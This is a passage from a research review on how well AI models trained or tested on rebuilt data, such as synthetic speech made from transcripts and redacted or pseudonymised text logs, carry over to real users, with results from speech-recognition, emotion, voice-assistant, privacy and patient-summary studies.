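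*When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the case of a company that has deleted its calls. The researchers had 54 hours of real calls between bank customers and agents, and made synthetic versions from the same transcripts. Their recogniser had trained only on audiobooks. After further training by imitation, its error rate on real calls was 10.27% when it was trained on the recordings and 36.71% when it was trained on the synthetic speech. Two-thirds of the errors in the synthetic case were added words, because the recogniser often kept writing fluent text after the speaker had finished.

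Reinforcement learning after imitation, which rewarded transcripts with fewer errors, lowered the error rate to 20.21% with synthetic speech and 9.49% with recordings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the recogniser to produce every word of the transcript even where the synthetic audio has a glitch, so it learns to write words that the audio does not support. A reward for the whole transcript penalises those words. Kyutai's preference training also compares whole replies, but the bank-call study did not test that method.

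The gap can also be small. When Alharthi and colleagues trained a larger version of Whisper on ten hours of audiobook speech, its error rate was 3.1% with human recordings and between 3.3% and 4.5% with audio from three synthesisers. Whisper had already been trained on a lot of human speech, and synthetic speech resembles reading aloud. The bank-call recogniser had neither advantage, and the studies do not show which mattered more.

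### Emotion does not carry over

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for emotion in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*. Emotion matters here because the right reply to a distressed caller depends on it. The team transcribed human recordings and had synthesisers read the transcripts with a chosen emotion. Annotators removed clips whose emotion was unclear. The team then trained one emotion recogniser on human speech and another on the synthetic versions.

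The table gives the share of clips that each recogniser labelled correctly. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations with four emotion labels. In TESS, speakers read the same text in seven emotions, so the words give no clue to the emotion, and random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Training speech | Human IEMOCAP (%) | Human TESS (%) | Synthetic IEMOCAP (%) | Synthetic TESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
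| Human | 71.28 | 99.64 | 49.58 | 15.31 |
| Synthetic | 55.67 | 15.00 | 89.20 | 91.84 |

Neither recogniser performed well on the kind of speech it wasn't trained on. The one trained on synthetic speech identified every neutral clip in the human TESS recordings, but no more than 2.5% of the clips for any other emotion. An assistant with this weakness would miss almost every distressed caller, even though it would score 92% on a test using synthetic speech.

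The result weakens one of the remedies described earlier for the support line, labelling each call "distressed" or "not distressed" before deleting the audio. Ge and colleagues gave the synthesiser such labels and checked by ear that the emotion came through, yet the recogniser trained on its output still failed on human recordings. The synthetic emotion convinced listeners but differed from human emotion in ways that affected the model's performance.

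To find the source of the difference, the team tested the two stages of one synthesiser separately. The first stage generates speech tokens from text, and the second turns them into sound. A recogniser trained on human speech identified 83.93% of emotions in a set of original TESS recordings. When the team converted the recordings into speech tokens and back into sound, accuracy was 84.07%. When the synthesiser generated the tokens from text, accuracy fell to roughly 30%, and it reached only about 50% after annotators had removed the weak clips. Hilmes and colleagues had found the same pattern in word recognition. Passing real recordings through the last stage of their synthesiser raised the error rate only from 7.5% to 7.6%. In both cases, the loss occurs mainly when the software predicts from text how a person would have spoken.

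A simple classifier using the emotion recogniser's internal representations could distinguish human from synthetic speech 99.81% of the time, but could identify the emotion only 59.86% of the time. This creates a risk that a model trained on rebuilt contexts will tie the behaviour it learns to the sound of a synthesiser.

There is some contrary evidence for tasks that depend on words. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues, 2026) examined a recogniser built on a language model. Its early and middle layers clearly separated human from synthetic speech, but in the last layer the two kinds of speech largely overlapped. Behaviour that depends on later processing may therefore transfer more easily than behaviour that depends on tone.

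### What synthetic speech lacks

The most obvious possible causes of the gap are too few voices, clean recording conditions and unnatural timing. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2022) measured all of these in *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions*. A recogniser trained on their basic synthetic speech made 3.66 times as many errors on human speech as its control. Varying the voice, pitch, loudness and speed more realistically, and adding noise and echo, reduced the ratio to 3.31, with noise and echo helping most. When the team copied the true average values from each recording, the ratio was still 3.24, so most of the difference lay in something these averages did not capture. In *Beyond Oversmoothing* (2024), the same researchers reached a ratio of 1.46 with a different type of synthesiser and more training data, but still described the remaining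 gap as large.

Adding voices seems to do little. With the same total number of clips, Goodarzi and colleagues got an error rate of 17.4% using voices cloned from five children and 17.0% using voices cloned from 80. The synthetic voices that Labrak and colleagues made for bank calls differed from one another more than the real callers' voices did, but they were no substitute for real calls. A person's speech also varies from one sentence to the next, whereas a typical synthesiser says a given sentence in much the same way each time.

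In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) separated some of these factors more directly. They made a series of synthetic copies, or twins, of each of 507 Turkish recordings, adding the speaker's pitch, a clone of the speaker's voice, the recording channel (its background noise, frequency balance and compression) and the speaking rate. They then ran six existing recognisers on the recordings and the copies. If the copies are faithful, the recognisers should make about as many errors on them as on the originals and do badly on the same sentences.

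They also calculated how many randomly chosen human recordings would be needed to estimate a recogniser's true error rate as accurately as each synthetic set does. The table shows the results for one synthesiser, XTTS.

| Version of the 507 clips | Agreement on which sentences are hard (1 = perfect) | Error rate relative to the recordings (points) | Worth in human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard voice | 0.38 | −5.7 | 9 |
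| Standard voice with similar pitch | 0.38 | −7.9 | 5 |
| Standard voice with the real channel | 0.35 | −1.8 | 45 |
| Clone of the speaker | 0.44 | +0.5 | 32 |
| Clone with the real channel | 0.44 | +5.2 | 19 |
| Clone with the real channel and speaking rate | 0.41 | +13.5 | 3 |
| The original recordings | 1 | 0 | 251 |

There are only 251 recordings because the team selected them for a good voice match, so they are not a random sample.

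The channel mainly affected how hard the speech was overall. It helped when the synthetic voice was too easy to recognise and hurt when the voice was already hard enough. Cloning the speaker had more effect on which sentences were hard. The improvement with XTTS was too small to be conclusive, but with a second synthesiser, Chatterbox, agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Chatterbox clones with the real channel were worth 122 recordings, the best result in the study.

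The speaking-rate step made the mismatch much worse, possibly because XTTS becomes harder to understand when it changes speed, so this step is weak evidence about timing. Some of the remaining mismatch is random, since two synthetic versions of the same clone agreed at only 0.69. Tuncer and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from hesitation, emphasis and changes of pace within a sentence. They tested existing recognisers and trained none, so their results show what makes a copy behave like a recording in a test, which may differ from what makes it useful for training.

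Hesitation is probably a bigger problem in conversation than in reading. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Tay, Ma and colleagues built a test of recognisers entirely from human speech because synthesisers fail to reproduce hesitations, broken-off phrases and unsteady pronunciation. A model like Moshi could also use these sounds to judge whether a speaker has finished.

### Mixing in real recordings

The simplest remedy is to add some human recordings. Kumar and colleagues added different amounts of real speech to their 54 hours of synthetic bank calls and trained using reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. The error rate was 22.09% with no real speech, 15.51% with five hours and 14.03% with ten. Training on all 54 hours of real speech alone gave 10.78%, so five hours closed 58% of the gap and ten hours closed 71%.

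Adding more synthetic speech sometimes raised the error rate. When training used one hour of recordings, the error rate was 16.77% with 25 hours of synthetic speech and 20.32% with 54 hours. When training used all the real calls, adding the full synthetic set raised the error rate from 10.78% to 12.61%.

Labrak and colleagues came closer to matching real speech on the same collection of calls, starting from a recogniser whose error rate was already only 10.90%. Training on all the real speech reduced the rate to 8.68%. Training on a quarter of the real speech, about 13.6 hours, and all the synthetic speech gave 9.74%. Adding the echo of real rooms to the synthetic audio lowered this to 9.20%, and also adding a small module that let the recogniser draw on all its layers lowered it to 8.70%, almost the same as with all the real speech. Although the echo made the synthetic audio more useful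 for training, it also made it sound less natural, reducing the predicted listener rating from 4.36 to 1.34 out of 5. The real calls scored 2.08.

Neither study reports how well the small real set would have done alone, so the recordings by themselves may account for some of the improvement attributed to the mixture. The remedy is also harder to apply to feedback, because the recordings in these experiments came with correct transcripts, so the real and synthetic audio taught the same task. If a company adds a few hours of ordinary calls to its synthetic ones, the model is trained on real voices but learns the corrected behaviour only on synthetic audio. The company would also need some real calls with feedback attached, from users who agree to let it keep them.

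Ge and colleagues trained an emotion recogniser on about 40,000 human and 4,000 synthetic clips. It averaged 73% and 89% on the two kinds of speech it was trained on, but only 49% on speech from synthesisers it had not encountered. It had apparently learnt cues specific to each source of audio, and training designed to remove information about the source did not fix this.

### Adding a weight difference

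A second remedy needs no real recordings from the calls the company has lost, as long as it has recordings of something else. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Su, Farn and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition*, start with a source domain, such as requests for music, for which they have recordings. They train one copy of a recogniser on the recordings and another on synthetic versions, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. The difference should represent what the recogniser gains from human audio. They add it to a recogniser trained on synthetic speech from the target domain, for which they have only text:

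θ(new) = θ(target, synthetic) + λ [θ(source, real) − θ(source, synthetic)]

Here θ stands for the weights, and λ controls how much of the difference to add. The method assumes that human and synthetic speech differ in roughly the same way in both domains.

The team tested this on spoken commands in 18 domains, treating each in turn as the target and the other 17 as the source. Without any audio from the target domain, the recogniser's error rate averaged 27.13%. Synthetic speech from the target domain reduced this to 21.16%, and the weight difference reduced it to 19.04%. Results varied widely across domains, with the error rate falling from 23.51% to 17.03% on music commands but rising from 15.45% to 20.38% on weather commands.

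The benefit also depended on the synthesiser. With each of two other synthesisers, it was only about half a percentage point in tests on four domains. Differences calculated from different synthesisers sometimes pointed in nearly opposite directions, so a company would have to calculate the correction with the same synthesiser it used to rebuild its calls. The team did not train a recogniser on real speech from the target domain, so the share of the gap they closed is unknown. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) describes a later use of the idea in handwriting recognition, applying a correction learnt on Italian to Spanish.

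For a voice assistant, the source domain could be calls from users who let the company keep their recordings. Comparing the two models needed for the subtraction would also directly test transfer on those calls. Su and colleagues tested only recognition, so it is not known whether such a correction would preserve an assistant's learnt behaviour.

### From word errors to an assistant's behaviour

Word error rate counts every word equally, but an assistant's actions may depend on one. Tay and colleagues give the example of "delete" and "delete all". Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, measured both word error rate and callsign accuracy on radio messages at Daytona Beach airport. Adding 288 synthetic messages to 673 real ones cut a recogniser's word error rate from 26.09% to 21.88%, but the number of messages with the aircraft's full callsign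 correct fell from 79 to 76 out of 133. That drop is too small to prove harm, but it shows no improvement in identifying aircraft. The reduction in word error rate was also inconsistent. When Park and Yang repeated the training five times, synthetic speech lowered the rate by an average of only 0.875 points and helped in three of the five runs.

Speech recognition also avoids the main problem of a lost record, which is that the right answer may have depended on something nobody wrote down. For a recogniser, the transcript contains the complete right answer, so these experiments test only whether synthetic audio is realistic enough.

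In another respect, speech recognition results may make rebuilding look worse than it is. The bank-call recogniser had to learn from synthetic audio how telephone speech sounds. An assistant that already understands its users has to learn only what to say to them, so small flaws in the audio may matter less. Recognisers trained on recordings with disguised voices, such as those of Xiao and colleagues, can also come much closer to their controls, because the audio keeps more of the original speaker's delivery.

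## Voice assistants tested on human recordings and on synthetic copies

Word error rates don't measure whether an assistant behaves the same way with a human recording and a rebuilt copy. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on existing voice models, without training any.

### The same conversations, recorded and re-synthesised

Forty-seven people held 452 unscripted conversations with GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and continued each one until the model made a mistake. The recordings contain hesitations, changes of mind and background noise. To test a model, the team gives it the whole conversation, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier replies as text, and scores only its answer to the user's last turn. The person who made the recording wrote a checklist for that answer, and the model passes only if its answer meets every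 item.

The tasks test whether the model can remember details that the user mentioned earlier, keep following instructions, stay consistent with its own statements, and keep track when users correct themselves. The team calls the last skill voice editing.

Gosai and colleagues made the synthetic copies much as Kyutai rebuilt its users' speech. They transcribed each user turn with Whisper and had an OpenAI synthesiser read the transcript aloud. They left out 67 conversations that depended on tone of voice or background sound, or that included interruptions or the user speaking to somebody else. The table shows the share of the remaining 385 conversations that each model passed.

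| Model | Form of reply | Human speech (%) | Synthetic speech (%) | Change in conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Text | 55.58 | 56.62 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 47.53 | 49.09 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | Text | 41.56 | 42.86 | +5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 25.97 | 27.79 | +7 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Text | 27.27 | 28.05 | +3 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | Text | 15.84 | 17.92 | +8 |
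| GPT Realtime | Text | 24.16 | 29.35 | +20 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Speech | 24.42 | 23.64 | −3 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | Speech | 14.03 | 13.77 | −1 |
| GPT Realtime | Speech | 20.52 | 20.00 | −2 |

When the models replied in text, all seven scored higher on synthetic speech than on human speech, with an average relative gain of 7.5%. Much of that average came from GPT Realtime, which gained 21.5%, and GPT-4o Mini, which gained 13.1%. The other five gained between 1.9% and 7.0%. In absolute terms, the average pass rate rose by only two points, from 34% to 36%.

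When three of the models replied in speech, they scored an average of 2.5% lower on the synthetic copies than on the human recordings. Gosai and colleagues suggest that later training may have fitted these models to human input, but the difference amounts to only six conversations in total, too few to support an explanation. The results show more clearly that the form of the reply matters. GPT Realtime passed 20 more conversations with the copies when it replied in text, but the copies gave it no advantage when it replied in speech.

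The results by skill show where the text gains came from.

| Skill | Text replies: human speech (%) | Text replies: synthetic speech (%) | Spoken replies: human speech (%) | Spoken replies: synthetic speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering details | 34.05 | 34.88 | 19.38 | 20.54 |
| Following instructions | 37.12 | 38.95 | 20.80 | 18.52 |
| Staying consistent | 34.18 | 35.62 | 24.47 | 26.58 |
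| Voice editing | 30.24 | 33.70 | 14.89 | 12.94 |

Voice editing improved most in text. According to the team, this is because transcription and synthesis fail to reproduce hesitant or unintelligible speech, so the resulting version is slower, tidier and easier to follow.

Some of the consistency tasks test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. For example, a model may abandon a correct answer because the user questions it. Pass rates on the consistency tasks were only one or two points higher with synthetic speech, so the synthetic copies seem to put about as much pressure on the model as the original recordings. However, other tasks in the category involve no such pressure. In one, the assistant has to keep a hiker's menu above 3,000 calories while the hiker swaps energy bars for fruit. The average could therefore hide a change that affected only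 sycophancy.

The team also gave some models the transcripts as text. Gemini 3 Pro passed 49.87% of the conversations as text and 56.62% as synthetic speech made from the same transcripts. The synthetic speech contains no information about the user that the transcript lacks, so the difference probably comes from how the model handles the two kinds of input. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with the synthetic speech, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did better with the text. A developer with only transcripts could train on them directly, but these results suggest that rebuilt audio is closer to the real context for some models.

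The comparison leaves out the cases where rebuilding loses the most information. In one of them, a user mentions buying "one of these cool things" at a drugstore while something vibrates in the background, and later asks how to use it. Gemini 3 Pro inferred from the buzzing that it was an electric toothbrush. Other models suggested a face mist or bug spray. On the 67 conversations the team set aside, Gemini 3 Pro passed 49.25% when given the recordings and 34.33% when given the transcripts.

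### How a transcript can lose a correction

In another conversation, a woman planning a boat trip says that she and her husband will leave on Thursday the 13th, then says "oh, actually, no" and changes the date to Wednesday the 12th because she dislikes the number 13. Suppose the assistant replied that they were leaving on the 13th, she rejected the reply, and somebody wrote a better one giving the 12th. The developer then deletes the recording. What a model learns from the two replies depends on the transcript. The three invented transcripts below show the possibilities.

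The recogniser might reduce the sentence to "We're leaving on Wednesday the 12th." The better reply still fits, but the correction is missing. The model can get the date right by repeating the only one it received, so it learns nothing about changes of mind from the pair.

If the recogniser instead keeps the first date and loses the hesitant words after it, the synthetic user says they are leaving on the 13th. The preferred reply now contradicts the user, and training on it rewards the model for changing a date it received correctly.

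The recogniser might also keep both dates but drop "oh, actually, no", so the synthesiser would read out two incompatible plans in the same even voice. A model could still learn that the later date is usually the correct one, but it would not learn to recognise the words and changes of pace that mark a correction.

The tidied version makes a test easier, and the other two make it harder or unfair. The average gain of 3.5 points in voice editing with text replies could therefore be the net result of larger gains and losses. For training, the average matters less than the number of pairs in which the approved reply is now wrong. A developer could find some of these pairs by checking whether the details in each approved reply still appear in the transcript.

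### Choosing a tool

Small details matter more when an assistant acts on what it hears. In *VoxMind*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 470 hours of synthetic speech to train an existing speech model, StepAudio2, to call software tools. The model's overall score rose from 34.88 to 74.57 on a test that was also synthetic.

The test of the trained model on human speech used 150 written requests from another dataset, which people recorded and a synthesiser also read aloud. The model chose the right tool for 86.00% of the human recordings and 93.33% of the synthetic ones. It filled in the tool's settings correctly, such as the name of a product to look up, for 60.67% and 67.33%. The human recordings therefore led to 11 fewer correct tool choices and 10 fewer requests with correct settings.

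The speakers recorded 90 of the requests normally, 20 with stutters, 20 with hesitations or self-corrections, and 20 in noisy places. Liang and colleagues give only the totals, so the gap might be small for ordinary speech and large for the rest. If the 60 difficult recordings caused the entire loss, tool choice on them was about 18 points worse than on their synthetic copies.

The synthetic test also favoured the model, because the test voice came from the same family of synthesisers as the training data. Liang and colleagues regard such tests as slightly optimistic but still informative. Their comparison shows how much the synthetic test overstated one trained model's performance, but it cannot show that synthetic training caused the gap. To show that, they would have needed to run the original StepAudio2 on both sets of recordings or train a matched model on human speech.

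### Behaviour that depends on who is speaking

Two other teams trained models on synthetic speech and found that the new behaviour carried over to human voices. In both cases, the right reply depends on telling one speaker from another.

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a shared voice assistant can keep one person's secrets from another. In the easiest task, a user shares a secret and asks the assistant to tell nobody. In the next, the assistant may repeat the secret only to the person who shared it, whom it has to recognise by voice. In the hardest, nobody asks for secrecy, and the assistant has to infer that something like a worry about medical results is private.

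The team tested nine existing models on synthetic conversations, then had 18 volunteers read some of the scripts aloud, which gave 586 human recordings. The main findings also held on these recordings. Most openly available models were right about half the time on the two tasks that depend on the speaker, whether the voices were human or synthetic. This agreement is only weak evidence that the copies are good, because a model that ignores voices will score about 50% on any recording. In a separate test with real speakers, one of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni, was 50.12% accurate at judging whether two clips came from the same person.

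Results from stronger models are more informative. When only the owner was allowed to have the secret, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 76.05% of the time with synthetic English speech and 74.92% with human speech. On the easiest task, switching from synthetic to human speech raised its score from 81.42% to 90.83% but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 79.92% to 72.44%. With fewer than 300 human recordings in each language, shifts of five or six points could easily be chance, but both shifts on the easiest task are larger. The synthetic test was better at predicting which models would do well than at predicting their exact scores.

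Wang and colleagues then trained Kimi-Audio, an open model, on about 4,000 hours of synthetic conversations, most of them about secrets, along with general speech tasks.

In *Still Between Us?*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how voice assistants handle interruptions from a second speaker. In one example, a person asks who developed the Xbox, and somebody else says, "No, ask who made the PlayStation instead." Kimi-Audio treated this as one person changing their mind and answered "Sony". Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni to recognise the second speaker, then either mention the remark to the first speaker if it was useful or ignore it if it was irrelevant. Their human test set has 100 clips, of which 16 come from recorded meetings, 25 from the sitcom *Friends*, and 59 from four people re-enacting the synthetic test's scripts.

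The table compares each model before and after training. The first six rows show Kimi-Audio's accuracy on the privacy tasks, and the last row shows how often Qwen2.5-Omni followed the intended strategy for interruptions.

| Task | Synthetic speech: before → after (%) | Human speech: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling nobody, English | 73.0 → 88.1 | 64.0 → 82.4 |
| Telling nobody, Chinese | 38.3 → 79.4 | 34.5 → 80.5 |
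| Telling only the owner, English | 49.6 → 83.9 | 48.9 → 87.7 |
| Telling only the owner, Chinese | 50.3 → 79.3 | 51.2 → 85.6 |
| Recognising a secret unprompted, English | 50.1 → 77.6 | 52.0 → 80.3 |
| Recognising a secret unprompted, Chinese | 51.6 → 82.9 | 49.8 → 77.1 |
| Handling an interruption | 24 → 83 | 17 → 60 |

On the privacy tasks, the improvement was about as large with human voices as with synthetic ones. This is good evidence that a safety behaviour transferred, and it is stronger than VoxMind's because Wang and colleagues also tested the untrained model on the human recordings. But neither they nor Lee and colleagues trained a matched model on human speech, and such a model might have done better still.

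Training improved the handling of interruptions by 59 points on synthetic speech and 43 on human speech, although Lee and colleagues describe the gains as comparable. The trained model still mishandled 17% of synthetic interruptions and 40% of human ones. A separate rating of how helpful the replies were rose from 3.21 to 4.25 out of 5 on human speech, as large a gain as on synthetic speech.

Some of the privacy results also come only from synthetic voices. In one such test, Wang and colleagues had a second speaker press for the secret with claims such as "I'm his mother, you can tell me", which lowered the trained model's accuracy in English from 83.93% to 79.79%. A person who sounds frightened might be more persuasive than a synthesiser reading the same words, so the small drop may understate how easily human speakers could obtain a secret.

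### When synthetic training teaches the model to ignore the voice

An earlier version of Lee and colleagues' model shows that a model trained on synthetic audio can score well without learning to use the voice. They trained it on two-speaker interruptions and ordinary one-speaker requests, and it handled 82% of the synthetic interruptions as intended. They then took scripts that could plausibly come from one person changing their mind and synthesised each in a single voice. The model wrongly treated 67% of these as interruptions, because it had learnt to recognise the wording of an interruption and made little use of who was speaking.

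To correct this, the team added about 8,000 training examples in which one voice speaks both parts of an interruption script. The same words then required different replies depending on the voice, so the model could no longer rely on the wording. Its false-alarm rate fell from 67% to 16%, and it still handled 83% of genuine interruptions correctly.

The same method could help with the distressed caller. A developer who knows which reply suits which voice could synthesise each sentence in both a calm and a distressed voice and pair each version with a different reply. But the emotion experiments by Ge and colleagues suggest that what an assistant learns from synthetic voices might not transfer to human ones.

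Lee and colleagues tested for false alarms only on synthetic speech. All 100 clips in their human set contain an interruption, so a model that treated every change of mind as a second speaker could score well on that set.

### Why some behaviour carried over better

Success seems to depend on whether the people in the recordings did something that the synthetic version left out, rather than on safety.

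The VoxPrivacy volunteers read from scripts. Their recordings added accents, rooms and microphones but kept the words and turn order of the synthetic version. The researchers also knew that the cue that mattered was who was speaking, and they gave each speaker a different synthetic voice, so the cue was present in training and in both tests.

In Audio MultiChallenge, the human speech was recorded first, and nobody had written down which features of it mattered. To keep every correction and pause in the synthetic copy, the transcript had to capture them and the synthesiser had to reproduce them. A company that has deleted its recordings faces the same problem, although it can still give each turn a suitable voice if its log shows who was speaking.

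VoxMind and the interruption study fall between these cases. Both teams began with text, but VoxMind's speakers added stutters and noise, and 41 of the 100 interruption clips came from meetings and television. Lee and colleagues also discarded any test clip that Whisper did not transcribe perfectly. This filter makes it easier to attribute errors to speaker confusion, but it removes the unclear speech an assistant would hear in a kitchen or car. Even with this filter, their model did much worse on the human clips.

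Synthetic tests predicted the ranking of models better than their failure rates. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the ranking stayed much the same, and it was also fairly stable in Audio MultiChallenge, where the top three models kept their places on synthetic speech. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but one deciding whether an assistant is reliable enough to release needs the actual failure rate.

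### Replies judged by reading and by listening

The comparisons so far have kept the right reply fixed and changed only the user's speech. But feedback also depends on how the person giving it receives the assistant's reply. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested whether people prefer the same replies when they read them as when they hear them.

The team took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of text conversations between people and language models, with two replies to each. One group read the replies and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each reply had about nine ratings from readers and nine from listeners, on a scale from 1 to 100. The team did not train a model.

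For each prompt, the team compared the average ratings of the two replies. Readers and listeners favoured the same reply for 53 prompts out of 100, about what chance would give. If a developer labelled 1,000 similar pairs by reading them, then trained a voice model on synthetic versions, listeners would agree with about 530 of the labels at that rate. The data would barely favour the replies that users like to hear.

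Part of the disagreement is probably noise. Many pairs contain two replies of similar quality, and even two groups of readers would not always choose the same one. When Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a clear winner, agreement rose, though fewer pairs remained. Ratings averaged over nine people were fairly consistent, at 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, where 1 is perfect. These figures describe ratings of individual replies, which differ partly because some prompts produce better replies than others. The choice between two replies to one prompt can be much less stable, so the figures do not settle how much of the disagreement is noise.

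There is better evidence that listening itself changes preferences. A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could vary by prompt. On average, listening favoured neither reply, so a developer could not correct the labels by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The difference was more regular for length, as both groups rated longer replies higher but the effect was weaker among listeners. Training on text labels could therefore make a voice assistant talk for longer than its users want.

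Asking people to read the assistant's side of the conversation can produce misleading feedback even if the developer has a perfect recording of the user's voice. The feedback and ratings for Moshi also came from transcripts, so they have the same weakness.

The disagreement may be smaller for some kinds of feedback. A false statement is false, and a tip on breaking into a house is harmful, whether someone reads or hears it. Broukhim and colleagues removed offensive and distressing material, so their 100 prompts provide little evidence about safety judgements. Written labels should be most reliable for clear errors and refusals, and least reliable for length, tone and style.

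For those qualities, the developer could collect new judgements after making the synthetic audio. Audio models may be able to do some of this work. When Broukhim and colleagues asked GPT-4o models to rate the same replies, the models' ratings differed from people's averages by 12.27 points for audio and 14.29 for text. The developer should not simply add new audio ratings to old text ones. Listeners rated the replies 7.29 points higher on average than the original PRISM users had, while readers' ratings were almost the same as the users'. In a combined dataset, a reply could therefore appear better only because its rater had heard it instead of reading it.

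## Training on text with personal details removed or replaced

A text log can preserve exactly what a user typed, but many developers alter their logs before training on them, to protect the people mentioned. *Redaction* replaces each personal detail with a blank or a label such as [NAME]. *Pseudonymisation* replaces it with a *surrogate*, a realistic false detail of the same kind. Software usually finds the details. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that detects and masks personal details, and the company says it can help keep them out of AI training (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026).

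Both methods turn the log into a rebuilt context, because users will type real names and dates after the model's release. The exception is a product that alters each prompt before the model receives it. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that replaces personal details with surrogates on the user's own device and restores the true details in the reply. The model receives only the surrogates, so they are its real context.

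### One log under both treatments

Suppose that in November 2026 a bar manager asks an assistant which of two employees is an adult. The assistant answers, "Priya is. Maya is 17," and the manager marks the reply as good. The table shows what could happen to the manager's message.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | Maya and Priya both want Saturday's shift. Maya's date of birth is 3 May 2009 and Priya's is 12 June 2006. Who is over 18? |
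| Plain labels | [NAME] and [NAME] both want Saturday's shift. [NAME]'s date of birth is [DATE] and [NAME]'s is [DATE]. Who is over 18? |
| Separate labels | [NAME_A] and [NAME_B] both want Saturday's shift. [NAME_A]'s date of birth is [DATE_A] and [NAME_B]'s is [DATE_B]. Who is over 18? |
| Surrogates | Ellen and Sofia both want Saturday's shift. Ellen's date of birth is 17 May 2009 and Sofia's is 26 June 2006. Who is over 18? |

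With plain labels, the approved reply becomes "[NAME] is. [NAME] is 17." It would read the same if Maya were the adult, so a model can reproduce it perfectly without working out who is who.

Separate labels fix that problem, but nothing in the message supports the new reply, "[NAME_B] is. [NAME_A] is 17," because the dates of birth have been removed. If the second person is the adult in half of such logs, the model that best fits them will pick each person half the time and state an age either way. A good assistant would instead ask for the dates of birth.

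Surrogates preserve the reasoning only if they preserve the facts the reply depends on. The surrogates in the table move both dates two weeks later, so Sofia is still 20 and Ellen is still 17. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, used software that similarly shifts dates in Swedish hospital records by a week or two. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, instead drew random dates between 2010 and 2022. Dates in that range would make both employees children and the approved reply false. Even a two-week shift can make a reply wrong if it is about somebody who is about to turn 18.

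### Two people under one label

*The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, tested existing models on puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps. With personal details redacted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the five-object puzzles fell from 100% to 8.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.4% to 4%. When the team redacted places, organisations and dates but left the names, Claude scored 95%, which suggests that its accuracy had fallen mainly because it could no longer tell people apart. The experiment involved no training, but a model trained on the redacted puzzles would receive correct answers that it could not derive from the text.

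Separate labels are easy to produce. In *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, Zhang, Paling and colleagues (2024) numbered each personal detail within its call. If Pam rings and asks for Jim, Pam is person 1 throughout the transcript and Jim is person 2. The team, from the telephone company Dialpad, trained Llama 2 on 13,000 conversations and 59,000 examples from elsewhere. The trained model beat GPT-4 and three other commercial models at summarising calls, listing follow-up tasks, and classifying each call's purpose and outcome.

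The Dialpad team also redacted the test calls, so the result shows that a model can learn to work with labels but leaves open whether it will then work with names. The team did not train a matched model on the original calls. They found that user and company names help with some tasks, and planned to try surrogates next.

### Replies that depend on a missing detail

The closest evidence that unsupported replies teach a model to invent facts comes from a study of summaries written for hospital patients. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, trained Llama 2 to write such summaries from one section of each patient's notes. The doctors who wrote the example summaries knew more than that section contained, so their summaries included facts missing from the model's input.

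Two senior medical students marked every statement that the section contradicted or did not support. The team removed or replaced those statements in 100 examples, then trained one model on the original examples and another on the cleaned ones. In summaries for 20 new patients, the first model averaged 2.60 unsupported or wrong statements per summary and the second averaged 1.55, or 40% fewer. Both models omitted between three and four important facts per summary, so the second did not reduce its errors by leaving more out.

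GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when the team put five examples in its prompt instead of training it. It averaged 0.70 such statements per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with the cleaned ones and 0.45 with no examples. Flawed examples may be worse than none, although 20 summaries are too few to establish a difference that small.

The facts were missing in this study because the team had shortened the notes, not redacted them, and the test notes were shortened in the same way. With a model trained on redacted chats, users would supply the missing details after release. The model might use them correctly and invent facts only when a user left something out, or it might have learnt to state ages and dates without checking the prompt. Hegselmann and colleagues' results are relevant to the first possibility, but testing the second would require prompts that contain the details.

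Some models invent missing details even without such training. When Pal and colleagues redacted the names in a puzzle, Claude and GPT-4o answered that information was missing, but Mistral 7B made up values for the labels and reasoned from them. Rewarding replies like "[NAME_A] is 17" would push other models to do the same.

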